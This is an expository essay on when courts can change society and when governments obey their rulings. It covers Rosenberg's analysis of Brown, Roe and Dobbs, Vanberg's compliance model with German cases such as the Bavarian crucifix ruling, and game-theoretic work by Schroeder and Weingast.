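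Congress gave Southern officials a financial reason to desegregate schools. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to cut off federal money to programmes that discriminated by race. This threat was weak on its own, because federal money made up only 4.6% to 11.1% of Southern states' school budgets in 1963–64. It became much stronger after the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 sent much more money to poor districts, many of them in the South. By 1971–72 the federal share was between 12% and 27.8%.

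The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (1966) found that many districts first adopted a desegregation policy in 1965–66, though adopting one did not mean that many children changed schools. The share of Black children in school with white children rose from at most 5.5% in every Southern state in 1963–64 to at least 80% in every one by 1972–73. Rosenberg gives most of the credit to federal money and the threat of losing it, and some to Southern towns' desire to attract industry and to a decline in white support for segregation. He accepts that courts helped once Congress had acted, partly because their orders gave nervous officials an excuse to comply.

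The table is also consistent with a larger judicial role than this. The biggest jump came after 1968, the year the Court demanded plans that would work immediately in *Green*. In *Alexander* it ended "all deliberate speed", rejecting a request from Mississippi school districts for more time that President Richard Nixon's administration had supported. Within about a year of *Alexander*, the share in the South was 86%. The Court had ruled against the executive's wishes, but Congress had authorized the withholding of federal funds five years earlier, and Nixon's officials then helped put the ruling into effect. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the court orders from those of the funding threats, because both reached the same districts at the same time.

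The Court later made it easier for schools to segregate again. In 1974 it rejected a plan to combine a city's schools with those of its suburbs, and in the 1990s it let districts drop their desegregation plans. Rosenberg's third edition attributes the return of segregated schools to the fading of the conditions that had made desegregation possible. But a district that wanted to abandon its plan needed only the Court's permission, and judges can grant permission much more easily than they can desegregate a school.

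### Soldiers at Little Rock

In 1957, a court order made Governor Faubus withdraw the National Guard from Central High School, but a violent crowd remained and the nine Black students still could not attend class safely. Eisenhower then sent the Army's 101st Airborne Division to protect them, and soldiers stayed for the rest of the school year.

The court had no authority over those soldiers. It depended on a president who had been unenthusiastic about *Brown* but was unwilling to let a governor and a mob defeat a federal court order. Jackson had changed his attitude to *Worcester* for a similar reason, once South Carolina's defiance threatened federal authority. Executives sometimes enforce rulings they dislike because they have their own interest in being obeyed. A court can benefit from that interest but cannot control when it arises or how long it lasts.

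The soldiers' effect at Little Rock did not last long. By June 1963, according to Rosenberg, only 69 of the 7,700 students at the city's formerly white junior and senior high schools were Black. Arkansas voters re-elected Faubus in a landslide in 1958, and Americans who answered a Gallup poll that December placed him among the ten men they most admired. The soldiers had made it harder to keep nine students out of one school, but they had not made resistance politically damaging for a Southern governor.

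### Whether a firmer order would have worked

Many of *Brown*'s supporters blame the Court's timidity for how little desegregation took place in the following decade. The legal scholar Charles Ogletree argued that "all deliberate speed" helped the opponents of integration, and the political scientist Michael McCann complained more generally of "timid judicial will". If they are right, the early figures in the table reflect a weak order and are little evidence of what a court could have done with a strong one.

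Rosenberg answers with cases in which the Court spoke clearly and still changed little. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Little Rock case, all nine justices ruled that violence could not justify delaying school desegregation, and each signed the opinion. Yet five years later, hardly any Black students had entered the city's white schools. The Court had also ruled against segregated seating on interstate buses in 1946 and segregated facilities for interstate passengers in 1960. When the Freedom Riders, an integrated group, tested these rulings by travelling through the South in 1961, mobs beat them in Birmingham and firebombed one of their buses outside Anniston, Alabama.

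He also describes the fight over voting rights. In 100 counties where the Justice Department brought 36 lawsuits, the share of Black residents registered to vote rose only from about 5% in 1956 to 8.3% in 1963. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 then let federal officials bypass local ones, and more than 300,000 Black Southerners registered within a few months.

In the voting cases, the courts had political support, but it made little difference until Congress took the job of registering voters away from the local registrars who were refusing to do it. Congress had already passed the laws on which the lawsuits relied, and the executive brought the suits. But the registrars still controlled the voter rolls, and the government had to sue them county by county.

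Dixon, a constitutional scholar at the University of New South Wales, still thinks that Rosenberg gives judges too little credit for how they design their orders. Research from other countries suggests that concrete deadlines and continued monitoring often help a court get a government to act, so the failure of a vague order doesn't show that every order would have failed. Her example of success is a 2001 case in which India's Supreme Court ordered a nationwide school lunch programme. But she and Rishad Chowdhury, who studied the case together, attribute the result partly to support from politicians and social movements, as Rosenberg would expect.

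A deadline in 1955 would probably have brought earlier defiance in Mississippi without increasing desegregation. It might have saved several years in the border states, where many officials were reluctant but persuadable.

### Abortion before and after Roe

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Court held that the Constitution protects a woman's right to an abortion. Doctors in the United States had already performed nearly 600,000 legal abortions in 1972. Rosenberg points out that eighteen states had already relaxed their laws to some degree. The number of legal abortions kept rising after *Roe*, though more slowly than in the years just before it.

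The hospitals, like the Southern schools, mostly did nothing. The great majority of non-Catholic general hospitals have never performed an abortion, and *Roe* did not require them to. But in *Doe v. Bolton*, decided the same day, the Court struck down a Georgia rule requiring abortions to take place in accredited hospitals. This let doctors and activists open clinics, and many did, because women wanted the service and could pay for it. This is Rosenberg's main example of a market carrying out a ruling.

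Clinics opened where there were customers and little hostility, so a national right was easy to use in some states and nearly useless in others. Rosenberg also thinks *Roe* weakened its supporters. The movement that had changed the law in eighteen states collapsed after its victory, while the movement against abortion grew enormously.

Rosenberg's verdict on *Roe* is not entirely consistent. In *Courting Disaster* he discusses it under the heading "The Decision That Didn't", but in his reply to critics he says that it did produce significant, though limited, social reform. Its effect depends largely on what would have happened without it, and Rosenberg finds it plausible that abortion would have become at least as accessible, since public support was growing and more states might have changed their laws. He notes that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supported abortion rights, thought the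 decision had come too soon.

He concedes that the reformers might have slowed after winning the most sympathetic states. This seems likely, because the remaining states would have been the hardest to persuade. At the end of 2025, thirteen states had total abortion bans, with limited exceptions, so *Roe* was restraining some legislatures by the time it fell. Rosenberg could reply that *Roe* had provoked much of the opposition behind those bans.

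### Rosenberg's forecast and the fall of Roe

Before the Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in June 2022, Rosenberg predicted that the worst outcome of such a ruling for supporters of abortion rights would be "only a modest decline" in legal abortions over the long run. He expected that some conservative states would ban abortion, but that much of the country would still support it and providers would still have a financial reason to offer it.

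The number of abortions has not declined. The Guttmacher Institute's *Guttmacher Releases Full-Year 2025 Abortion Incidence and Travel Data* estimates that clinicians provided 1,126,000 abortions in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Guttmacher supports legal abortion, but the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026) reaches almost the same total through a separate count. OSV News, a Catholic news service, reports that Guttmacher's 2025 figure is 21% higher than Guttmacher's 2020 figure. Neither total includes people who obtained pills without a clinician, which Guttmacher thinks has become more common since *Dobbs*.

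People in states with abortion bans found two main ways round them. About 142,000 people travelled to another state for an abortion in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Fewer patients traveled for abortions in 2025 as telehealth care increased* (2026). About 91,000 women in the thirteen states with total bans received pills through an online or telephone appointment, according to AFP's *Record surge in abortion pills in US states with bans* (2026). Their doctors often work under "shield laws", which protect a state's clinicians from legal consequences for treating patients in other states.

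Whether those 91,000 abortions were legal depends on which state's law one applies. Even without them, the number of abortions nationally did not fall. Guttmacher counted 1,036,000 in 2025 in states without total bans, about 11% more than in the whole country in 2020.

Rosenberg was therefore right that overturning *Roe* would not cause a collapse in abortions, and he named some of the right reasons. The third edition, as Dixon summarises it, cites clinics expanding in liberal states, companies paying for employees to travel, and providers supplying pills. But abortions were already increasing before 2022 and might have increased more without *Dobbs*, so the rise does not show that the ruling had no effect. The Society of Family Planning called the causes of the trend unclear in an earlier report, quoted in Axios' *Post-Dobbs abortions continue to increase* (2025).

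A national total also doesn't show what happened inside the states with bans. Within a hundred days of *Dobbs*, 66 clinics in fifteen states had stopped providing abortions. Births give some idea of how many women could not get round the bans. *US Abortion Bans and Fertility* (Suzanne Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared births in fourteen states that had banned abortion completely or after about six weeks with the number expected from earlier trends. It estimated about 22,000 additional births by the end of 2023, or 1.7% more than expected, with larger increases among groups such as women on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The number is small compared with a million abortions a year, though the effect on the women concerned is large. The estimate stops before most of the growth in abortion pills sent by post, so the effect on births may since have shrunk.

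*Dobbs* is an odd test of the constrained court view. The Court allowed states to ban abortion but did not order anyone to reduce the number of abortions. The states that wanted to ban it did so quickly. The ruling did not bind the doctors, patients and other states' legislators who then frustrated the bans.

### What counts as success

Several critics think Rosenberg attacked a position nobody held, because everyone knows that courts cannot change society alone. Rosenberg finds this baffling. The NAACP had spent most of its effort on litigation, and one reviewer, Malcolm Feeley, counted roughly 42 people whom the book quotes as believers in the power of courts. This shows that reformers relied heavily on courts. But people can litigate without much faith in judges if every other route looks worse, and Black Southerners who could not vote had little hope of moving Congress. Rosenberg says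 that a blocked legislature does not make courts more effective, and that activists could have put more effort into pressing national companies to stop discriminating in the South or registering voters elsewhere.

Other critics, including Feeley and the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, object to how Rosenberg measures success, because slow and uneven change can still be worth having. Rosenberg replies that he uses the reformers' own goals, and that the NAACP wanted to end segregation everywhere, not just to help a few plaintiffs. He adds that a constitutional right is supposed to apply to everyone immediately. His standard is fair for deciding whether a lawsuit was a good use of a movement's money, but it is worse for measuring a court's power, because it treats the border states' partial desegregation as a failure when it was a large change in ten years.

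Rosenberg had originally planned to argue that even when rulings fail to change behaviour directly, they put an issue on the agenda and inspire people to act. He looked hardest for these indirect effects, going through press coverage, opinion polls and the statements of civil rights activists, and found little sign that *Brown* had produced them. Martin Luther King did invoke the Supreme Court at the first mass meeting of the Montgomery bus boycott in 1955, but Rosenberg thinks the movement would have arisen anyway. McCann and others reply that these sources leave out much of how people come to believe they have rights.

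Rosenberg admits that social scientists cannot tell precisely what people are thinking or why, but he puts the burden of proof on those who claim an effect. That burden is hard to meet because inspiration leaves few records. Backlash is easier to document because angry legislators pass laws, and he is confident that *Brown* energised its opponents. His evidence gives more reason to doubt that *Brown* inspired people than to accept his stronger suggestion that the decision may have delayed civil rights.

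The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele asked how anyone could know what would have happened without the Court. Rosenberg agrees that nobody can know for certain, but offers a story in which *Brown* never happens. The civil rights movement still grows, and Congress still passes Title VI. A Southern school district is then required to segregate by state law and loses federal money if it does. It sues, and the Court strikes down the state law in a minor case. The story is plausible, but it assumes that the movement and the 1964 act owed almost nothing to *Brown*, which his critics dispute.

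Another problem with the theory is that its four conditions are broad. It is hard to think of a successful ruling that nobody rewarded, enforced, sold or was willing to carry out. The conditions can explain any outcome unless someone identifies them before the result is known. The *Dobbs* forecast is therefore more valuable than another old case, even though the result is ambiguous.

### Rulings that courts can carry out themselves

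In *The Nature of Supreme Court Power* (2011), Matthew Hall, another political scientist, drew a different distinction, between rulings that lower courts can put into effect and those that need people outside the courts. He tracked behaviour before and after rulings of both types and found that the Court usually succeeds when lower courts can put a ruling into effect, even if the public dislikes the result. When the Court needs outside officials, it succeeds if the ruling is popular and tends to fail if it is not.

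Criminal trials show why this might be so. If the Supreme Court holds that people have a right to burn the American flag, as it did in 1989, a prosecutor and most voters may disagree. But the prosecutor still has to go to court to convict anyone, and a judge who ignores the ruling can expect a higher court to reverse the conviction. After *Brown*, by contrast, a school board could keep its schools segregated without going to court, and Black families had to sue to stop it.

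This explains the mixed results of *Roe* better than a general claim that courts are weak. Judges could stop the prosecution of doctors by themselves, and abortion clinics could then open without fear of conviction. They had no similar control over hospitals that did not want to perform abortions, which carried on as before. *Dobbs* gave state courts back the power to punish doctors, which was enough to close clinics within weeks. But a doctor who mails pills from a state with a shield law is largely out of those courts' reach.

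Rosenberg says in *Courting Disaster* that courts can obstruct change more easily than they can create it, because dismantling a programme is easier than building one. Dixon thinks the US Supreme Court's power to obstruct now deserves more attention, because its recent rulings have restricted gun control and ended race-conscious university admissions. She suspects that blocking a policy also takes political support, but less than creating one does.

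Hall's distinction depends on lower courts obeying higher courts, which they do not always do. *Worcester v. Georgia* was a criminal case, and the Georgia court still refused to free the missionaries. After *Brown*, many Southern state judges were as committed to segregation as the governors were. A ruling on evidence or procedure also has less effect on police who never intended to bring a case to trial. Lower courts are reliable enforcers only if their judges expect higher courts to correct them and expect the jailer to obey.

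Public support also helps a court when it comes from people who can punish the official responsible for carrying out the ruling. Early polls found that a narrow majority of Americans approved of *Brown*, but the white voters who elected Mississippi's school boards and Arkansas's governor were overwhelmingly opposed. A politician there who complied risked losing office.

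## When a government obeys: Vanberg's model of compliance

Governor Faubus obstructed a federal court, and Arkansas voters re-elected him. If they had cared more about the court's authority than about segregation, he would have had a selfish reason to obey. The political scientist Georg Vanberg built a theory of compliance on this kind of self-interest. His 2001 article, *Legislative-Judicial Relations*, presents the theory as a game between a legislature and a court, and his 2005 book, *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, applies it to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

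Dahl's explanation for harmony between courts and lawmakers works less well in Germany. According to *Does Efficiency Trump Legality?* (Engel 2017), Germany's constitutional court has sixteen judges, who each serve a single twelve-year term. A seat therefore opens every nine months on average, much more often than on the US Supreme Court. But each house of parliament selects half of the judges by a two-thirds majority, so a new government usually needs the opposition's agreement to fill a seat. The government may therefore face a hostile court for years, and it needs some other reason to obey.

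### The game and the compliance condition

In its simplest form, the game has four moves. A governing majority decides whether to pass a law. If the law passes and someone challenges it, the judges uphold or annul it. If they annul it, the majority can comply by changing its policy, or evade the ruling by keeping the policy in another form. Voters may notice the evasion, and those who support the court may punish the majority.

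Judges have to guess how badly legislators want the policy, and legislators have to work out what the judges think of the law from earlier rulings and legal advice. Legislators have read the ruling by the time they choose whether to evade it, but evasion is still risky because they don't know whether voters will notice.

Two things affect this bet, according to Vanberg (2004), in *Transparency and Judicial Deference*. One is public support for the court. The other is transparency, which is the likelihood that enough citizens will notice an evasion and be convinced that it is one. The majority complies when

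**probability of being noticed × cost of the backlash > gain from evasion.**

Suppose that keeping the policy is worth 10 to the majority, in votes or whatever else it cares about, and that it would lose 30 in a public backlash. If the chance that the public notices evasion is 20%, the expected loss is 6, so the majority evades. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 15, so it complies. The majority complies once the chance exceeds one in three.

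The table shows the expected cost of evasion for other values, still with a gain of 10.

| Chance of notice | Backlash would cost 30 | Backlash would cost 15 | Backlash would cost 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 (evades) | 3 (evades) | 1.6 (evades) |
| 50% | 15 (complies) | 7.5 (evades) | 4 (evades) |
| 90% | 27 (complies) | 13.5 (complies) | 7.2 (evades) |

A court needs both public support and transparency because the majority weighs the loss from a public backlash multiplied by the chance that its evasion is noticed. Suppose the majority gains 10 by evading a ruling. If it loses only 8 in a backlash, it evades even when the evasion is certain to be noticed. If only one evasion in fifty is noticed, the loss has to exceed 500 before the majority complies.

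These numbers are invented, and the example simplifies a lot. It treats compliance as all or nothing, although a majority can carry out part of a ruling. It also treats the three quantities as independent, although politicians often care most about the issues that voters watch most closely. The punishment in the example is what legislators expect from voters, which may differ from what voters would do.

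Krehbiel (2016), in *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, uses the political scientist David Easton's distinction between specific support, which is approval of a court's decisions, and diffuse support, which is respect for the court as an institution even when its decisions are unpopular. A court that strikes down a popular law can't count on specific support, so it needs diffuse support from voters who like the law but would still be angry with a government that ignored the judges.

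### Why evasion requires a mistake

Working backwards from the last choice shows how the judges and legislators behave earlier in the game. If everyone can predict whether the majority would comply, the game has two possible equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

If the majority expects to lose more than it gains by evading a ruling, it would comply, so the judges can safely annul any law they consider unconstitutional. Legislators anticipate this and drop or soften the law. Scholars call this effect, which Hamilton expected, auto-limitation.

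The majority would evade a ruling if it expected to lose less than it gained by doing so. A court looks weak when the government ignores it, so judges who care about the court's reputation then uphold a law they would have preferred to annul. Legislators also anticipate this and pass the laws they want.

Nobody disobeys the court in either case. The government evades a ruling only when somebody has guessed wrong (for example, the judges expected voters to pay more attention than they did) or when the judges think a ruling is worth making even if the government ignores it. Telling a powerful court from a timid one requires looking at the laws the legislature passed and the judges upheld.

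### Crucifixes in Bavarian classrooms

Vanberg's book begins with a German ruling that changed very little. Bavaria required every public elementary school classroom to display a crucifix. Some parents who followed the philosopher Rudolf Steiner objected to their children having to learn "beneath the cross". In August 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the requirement void because it violated religious freedom.

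Church leaders condemned the ruling, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl called it "incomprehensible". The court hurriedly issued a press release claiming that it had misworded the first sentence of its decision, and implying that it had ruled out only crosses that the state required. The press release did not end the opposition. Bavaria's premier, Edmund Stoiber, promised that the crucifixes would stay. One of the judges in the majority was so worried that he wrote a newspaper article on why people should respect a judicial ruling. More than 30,000 people demonstrated in Munich, and by the end of the year a campaign in Bavaria had collected over 700,000 signatures against the decision.

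In December the Bavarian parliament passed a new rule, supposedly to implement the ruling. It began by stating that every classroom displays a cross. If parents objected for "genuine and acceptable reasons", the principal had to look for a compromise and, if that failed, devise an individual solution that took account of the majority's wishes as far as possible. The rule never required anyone to take down a cross. One of the court's judges joked in a lecture, "There are more crucifixes hanging in Bavarian schoolrooms now than before the decision." The Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* concluded that almost nothing had changed in everyday school life.

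Hardly any German ruling has attracted more attention, so a lack of transparency in the ordinary sense cannot explain why the court lost. But most of the Bavarians who spoke up sided with the government, so Stoiber had little reason to expect a backlash for keeping the crosses and could probably expect one for removing them. In terms of the condition, the chance of notice was close to 100%, but being noticed did the government little harm or even helped it.

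But Bavaria wrote an objection procedure rather than simply leaving the old rule in place, as Stoiber's promise might have suggested it would. The procedure gave those parents a way to object that they had not had before, and it made it harder to prove that Bavaria had disobeyed. Vanberg's definition of transparency includes whether citizens are convinced, which matters because a government can evade a ruling openly if it makes the evasion look like an honest attempt to comply.

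### Party subsidies and the legislative veto

Germany's parties have received public money since 1959, and parliament and the court have argued about the terms ever since. By the late 1980s the law gave a fixed "base amount" to every party that won at least 2% of the vote in a federal election. In 1992 the court declared this unconstitutional. It reasoned that the base amount made parties too dependent on the state by partly freeing them from having to win votes, members and donations from citizens.

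Parliament's new law of 1994 paid a party one mark for each vote, plus a bonus of 0.30 marks for each of its first five million votes. Every party with at least five million votes therefore received the same bonus of 1.5 million marks, which made it another fixed payment for large parties. A smaller party's bonus did grow with its votes, so the new scheme was a little closer to what the court wanted than the old one. Prominent constitutional lawyers nevertheless thought the bonus was much the same as the base amount. When parliament later revised the law and converted the sums to euros, it kept a bonus, this time for the first four million votes.

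Fifteen Social Democrats refused to vote for the law on constitutional grounds, and President Richard von Weizsäcker delayed signing it, which no German president had done before. But the established parties all benefited from the subsidies, so the opposition had little reason to make the evasion an election issue. The details were also dull. This looks like a case in which the court had enough public support but voters were unlikely to notice the evasion, although nobody measured how many did.

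Vanberg describes something similar in the United States. Congress often gave executive agencies the power to make decisions but kept a "legislative veto", which let one house cancel a decision without passing a new law. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress removed the veto from some statutes, but over the next ten years it passed more than 200 new ones containing some form of legislative veto, usually by requiring an agency to get approval from a congressional committee. Louis Fisher, who documented this, attributed it to pragmatic agreements between Congress and the executive. Since both had accepted the arrangement, neither had much reason to complain about it in public.

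A government can also deliberately reduce transparency. Russia's regional governments routinely ignored Constitutional Court rulings against their claims to sovereignty, and one even refused to publish the rulings.

Vanberg chose these examples because evasion occurred, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. He cites a 1998 article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, according to which majorities routinely get round rulings that are expensive or politically damaging. That is a journalist's judgment, not a count. Evasion would also be difficult to count, because the theory predicts most of it where voters are least likely to notice, and researchers may miss it there too.

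### What the German court annulled

Vanberg's statistical test avoids this problem by looking at the judges instead of the government. If judges expect a majority to evade rulings that the public isn't watching, they should annul fewer laws in those cases. Engel describes the sample as all published decisions from 1983 to 1995 that directly concerned a statute and came from one of the court's two senates. The senates are the panels of eight judges that decide the court's most important cases. Vanberg looked for circumstances that made the court more or less likely to strike the statute down.

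| Circumstance | Annulment | Explanation in terms of the model | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court held an oral hearing | More likely | A hearing attracts public attention | Judges hold hearings on laws with serious flaws |
| A party that the court heard called the statute unconstitutional | More likely | Someone is ready to expose evasion | The argument persuaded the judges |
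| The statute concerned a complex area, such as economic regulation or social insurance | Less likely | Voters find evasion hard to recognize | Judges defer to specialists |
| The current government also considered the statute unconstitutional, after a change of majority | More likely | The government has no wish to evade | Nobody in power defended the law |

All four results fit the model, and Engel notes that Vanberg did not find that the court favoured one political side. But the other explanations are plausible too. The complexity result is especially hard to interpret, because the complexity that stops ordinary voters from following a law may also make judges hesitate to overrule it. The result about changes of government also fits Dahl's expectation that a court would do best against majorities that had already lost power.

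Oral hearings are a weak measure of public attention because the judges choose when to hold them. If judges hold hearings on the laws they are most worried about, they will annul laws more often after hearings even if they never think about evasion. Engel instead uses hearings as one of several signs that the court is taking a case seriously. Only four of the 36 senate decisions in his data for 2011 involved one.

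The test is also indirect, because it shows when judges struck down laws but not whether governments then obeyed. It supports the idea that German judges act as if the compliance condition were true, which they might do even if they were wrong about how governments behave.

### What judges and lawmakers have said

Vanberg also interviewed judges and legislators. He concluded from the interviews, case studies and statistics that strategic concerns influence judges, as well as the law and their own policy preferences.

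Judges sometimes talk about such concerns in public. In a 2016 lecture, Justice Susanne Baer of the German court described a case in which people had called on eight judges to stop the European Union, or at least Germany's part in it. She asked whether judges should consider the consequences for the stock market, the budget and life in Greece, or be "solid as a rock". She clearly had the consequences in mind, but her question doesn't show that they changed anyone's vote.

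Philipp Schroeder, another political scientist, interviewed former members of the German parliament and government between 2017 and 2019 for a paper called *Signalling non-compliance threats*. They told him they tried to anticipate the court's decisions, using its past rulings and the testimony of independent experts. One lawmaker said he asked himself "how great is the risk that I am willing to take?" He added that judges who wanted to get into politics should stand for parliament. A senior federal official told Schroeder that two ministries carefully vet every bill, but that policymakers will go ahead despite the risk where the court's position is unclear.

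These are a few anonymous recollections about whether to pass a risky law, not about whether to disobey a ruling afterwards. They support the model's account of the first move better than its account of the third, because a politician may pass a law hoping to win in court and still accept the ruling after losing.

### Judges who attract attention

Transparency is fixed in the simple game, but Krehbiel argues that judges can change it. Judges at many constitutional courts can choose to hold a public oral hearing, and he thinks they do so partly to make voters aware of a case in which the judges expect the government to resist.

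Vanberg illustrates the problem with professors' salaries. In 2010 the German court received a case claiming that the state of Hesse paid its professors so little that it violated the constitution. The governments of Hesse and of Germany both wanted the court to uphold the salaries, and both would have had to help carry out a ruling against them. Professors' pay was unlikely to draw mass protests. If the court ruled for the professors without attracting more attention to the issue, the governments could have raised salaries by a token amount and hoped that nobody cared.

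Krehbiel turned the argument into a formal model and tested it on German cases from 1983 to 2013. He concluded that the court does use hearings to deal with possible noncompliance, and found further support in the timing of its decisions. Vanberg's test treats a hearing as a proxy for public attention, which gives judges the confidence to annul a law. In Krehbiel's account, the judges may already want to annul the law and hold a hearing because they will need the attention. Both accounts assume that judges worry about evasion, but in Krehbiel's the hearing is part of the judges' plan, so it cannot be an independent cause of the ruling.

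Krehbiel's test doesn't show that hearings make governments obey, and neither would a simple comparison of compliance with and without hearings. If judges hold hearings mainly in the cases where they most fear resistance, compliance after a hearing might be no better than average even if hearings help a great deal, just as patients in intensive care die more often than people at home.

Jeffrey Staton found, in work published in 2006 and 2010, that the Mexican Supreme Court also tries to influence how much attention its rulings receive. German judges can do this by holding a hearing before they decide. Staton studied how the Mexican court promotes its decisions to the press. A press campaign can get a ruling into the newspapers without changing what the government does, so evidence on publicity covers only half of the compliance condition. Seeking publicity is also risky because journalists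 may misreport the ruling.

Courts can also make a ruling easier to understand. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) argue that judges can manage transparency through how they write opinions and press releases. If so, a court partly controls how complex a case is, although clear writing can't remove the complexity of a subject like social insurance.

Someone still has to tell voters when a government has evaded a ruling. Grundmanns, in *Mobilizing the Public*, criticizes earlier models for treating transparency as an abstract quantity and leaving out the people who create it, such as opposition parties and interest groups. In his model, if nobody mobilizes the public, the government always evades and the judges' decision has no effect on policy. If somebody does, voters can punish the government for evasion, but they can also turn against the court if they preferred the law it struck down,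 as many Bavarians did.

Grundmanns offers a model without data, and its bleakest result, that the government always evades when nobody is watching, follows directly from the assumption that it loses nothing by doing so. Real officials may obey an obscure ruling out of habit, on their lawyers' advice or because they believe in the rule of law. Vanberg's condition also leaves out these motives. If fear of voters were the only reason to comply, governments would ignore every unnoticed ruling that burdened them at all, and judges would have very little influence over the technical cases that make up much of their work. One could add the other motives to the condition as a loss that the government suffers from evasion even if nobody finds out. A government that gained 10 from evasion but lost 11 in this way would comply even in complete secrecy.

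### Lawmakers who ignore a warning

Politicians sometimes pass laws that the court seems certain to strike down, which is odd if they can anticipate its rulings. In December 2008 the German parliament allowed federal investigators to secretly monitor suspects' online activities. A constitutional lawyer had warned that the court had struck down nearly identical provisions in a state law only a few months earlier. In 2016 the court found several of the federal provisions unconstitutional too and told parliament to legislate again. Legal scholars soon complained that the new version complied with the ruling only superficially.

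Schroeder argues that passing such a law can work as a threat. In his game there are two types of lawmaker. A compliant one would give up the policy after losing in court, while a non-compliant one wants it enough to evade the ruling. The lawmaker knows its own type but the judges don't, and the lawmaker doesn't know whether the judges will find the law unconstitutional. The judges dislike leaving an unconstitutional law in force, and they are even worse off if they strike it down and the lawmaker ignores them.

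Let *p* be the judges' initial estimate of the chance that the lawmaker is non-compliant, and *q* the lawmaker's estimate of the chance that the law is unconstitutional. The equilibrium depends on whether each estimate is above or below its threshold. The threshold for *p* is *a*/(*a* + *k*), where *a* is how much the judges mind leaving an unconstitutional law in force and *k* is the damage evasion does to the court. The threshold for *q* is *b*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is how much a compliant lawmaker values the law and *c* is the harm from losing in court.

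| Equilibrium | Condition | What lawmakers do | What judges do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, with a free court | *p* and *q* both low | Both types pass the law | Strike it down whenever it is unconstitutional |
| Pooling, with a paralysed court | *p* high | Both types pass the law | Always uphold it |
| Partial pooling | *p* low, *q* high | The non-compliant type passes it, and the compliant type sometimes does | Sometimes strike it down if it is unconstitutional |

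In the two pooling equilibria, both types behave the same way, so the judges learn nothing from seeing a law pass. In the paralysed court, the judges expect evasion, so they stop challenging lawmakers at all and the court no longer acts as a check.

The threat works under partial pooling. Suppose that *a* and *k* are equal, so the judges will strike a law down as long as they think the chance of evasion is below 50%. Out of 100 lawmakers considering a law of doubtful constitutionality, 20 are non-compliant and all of them pass it. The equations imply that a quarter of the 80 compliant ones, another 20, also take the risk. So when the judges see such a law passed despite the warnings, they raise their estimate of the chance of evasion from 20% to 50%. At that point they gain no more from striking the law down than from upholding it, and they sometimes let it stand.

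Using data on German federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015, Schroeder found that the court was less likely to strike down a law if lawmakers had ignored advice that it was unconstitutional. This is surprising, because one would expect experts to warn about the laws most likely to be struck down. It fits the idea that judges back down when they face determined opponents. But lawmakers might also ignore advice because their own lawyers have good reasons to think it is wrong, and the court may agree with those lawyers.

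The result also goes beyond what the game predicts. As *q* rises in partial pooling, the judges strike down a smaller share of the unconstitutional laws, but more of the laws are unconstitutional. The two changes cancel out exactly, so the judges strike down the same share of all the doubtful laws that pass. If *c* is twice *b*, for example, that share is a third, whether the chance that each law is unconstitutional is 50% or 90%. The retreat would be visible only among laws that the judges privately think are unconstitutional, and outsiders can't identify those.

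In an earlier paper, *The political dynamics of constitutional review* (2018), Schroeder considered the years that often pass between a law and the ruling on it. A government can evade a ruling only if it is still in office when the ruling arrives, and in this model it wants to only if it cares enough about the issue. Suppose that losing in court lowers the government's payoff by 0.3, striking down the law lowers the court's payoff by 0.3, and keeping the policy is worth 1 to the government. If the government has a 20% chance of still being in office, it doesn't pass the law. If the chance is 50%, it passes a law it cares about, and the judges strike it down. If the chance is 90% and the judges are fairly sure that the government cares about the law, they uphold it.

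The court is freest when it rules long after a law has passed, and weakest on the issues that dominate current politics. Schroeder adds that a court that strikes down many laws may still have little authority, since governments may be passing those laws without much fear of losing in court.

This seems to contradict Vanberg, who expects a court to be stronger in prominent cases because voters are watching. Both effects could be real. Voters' attention makes evasion riskier, while the issue's importance to politicians makes evasion more tempting, and a famous case usually involves both. Schroeder's model can't show which effect is larger because it holds public attention fixed. It assumes that fear of voters is enough to stop evasion on minor issues but not on major ones.

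The crucifix case fits Schroeder's prediction better. Stoiber's party had governed Bavaria for decades, would very likely still be in office to write the new school rule, and obviously cared about the issue. According to his game, the judges should have upheld the old rule. Either they misjudged how Bavaria would react, or they thought the parents were right and ruled for them anyway.

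## Who makes a government pay for disobeying

Vanberg's compliance condition includes a public backlash, but it isn't obvious why voters would punish a government for disobeying a court. People who like a policy would have to turn against the politicians who kept it, and people who dislike it probably opposed those politicians already. Chilton and Versteeg, in *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*, divide the usual explanations for a court's authority into two families. In legitimacy theories, people respect the court as an institution, which is much the same as Easton's diffuse support. In functional theories, a court is useful enough to be worth obeying. Two functional theories give voters a selfish reason to punish defiance. A ruling may help voters act together, or it may reveal something they didn't know about the government.

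### Citizens who can resist only together

The political scientist Barry Weingast developed the first idea in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). A ruler can survive opposition from part of the country but not from all of it, so each group of citizens has to guess what the others will do before it risks opposing the ruler.

His game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler decides whether to violate their rights. The groups then decide, at the same time, whether to challenge him or acquiesce. A group loses something by challenging him, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join in. The payoffs below are invented but follow the logic of his game. Each group starts with 10, the ruler tries to take 4 from each, and a group that challenges him loses 1. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

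| | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | 9, 9 | 5, 6 |
| A acquiesces | 6, 5 | 6, 6 |

In one equilibrium both groups challenge, and in the other both acquiesce. Both groups do better in the first, but a group that expects the other to acquiesce should acquiesce too. With these numbers, A should challenge if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to. That threshold is what a group gives up by challenging, divided by the amount at stake.

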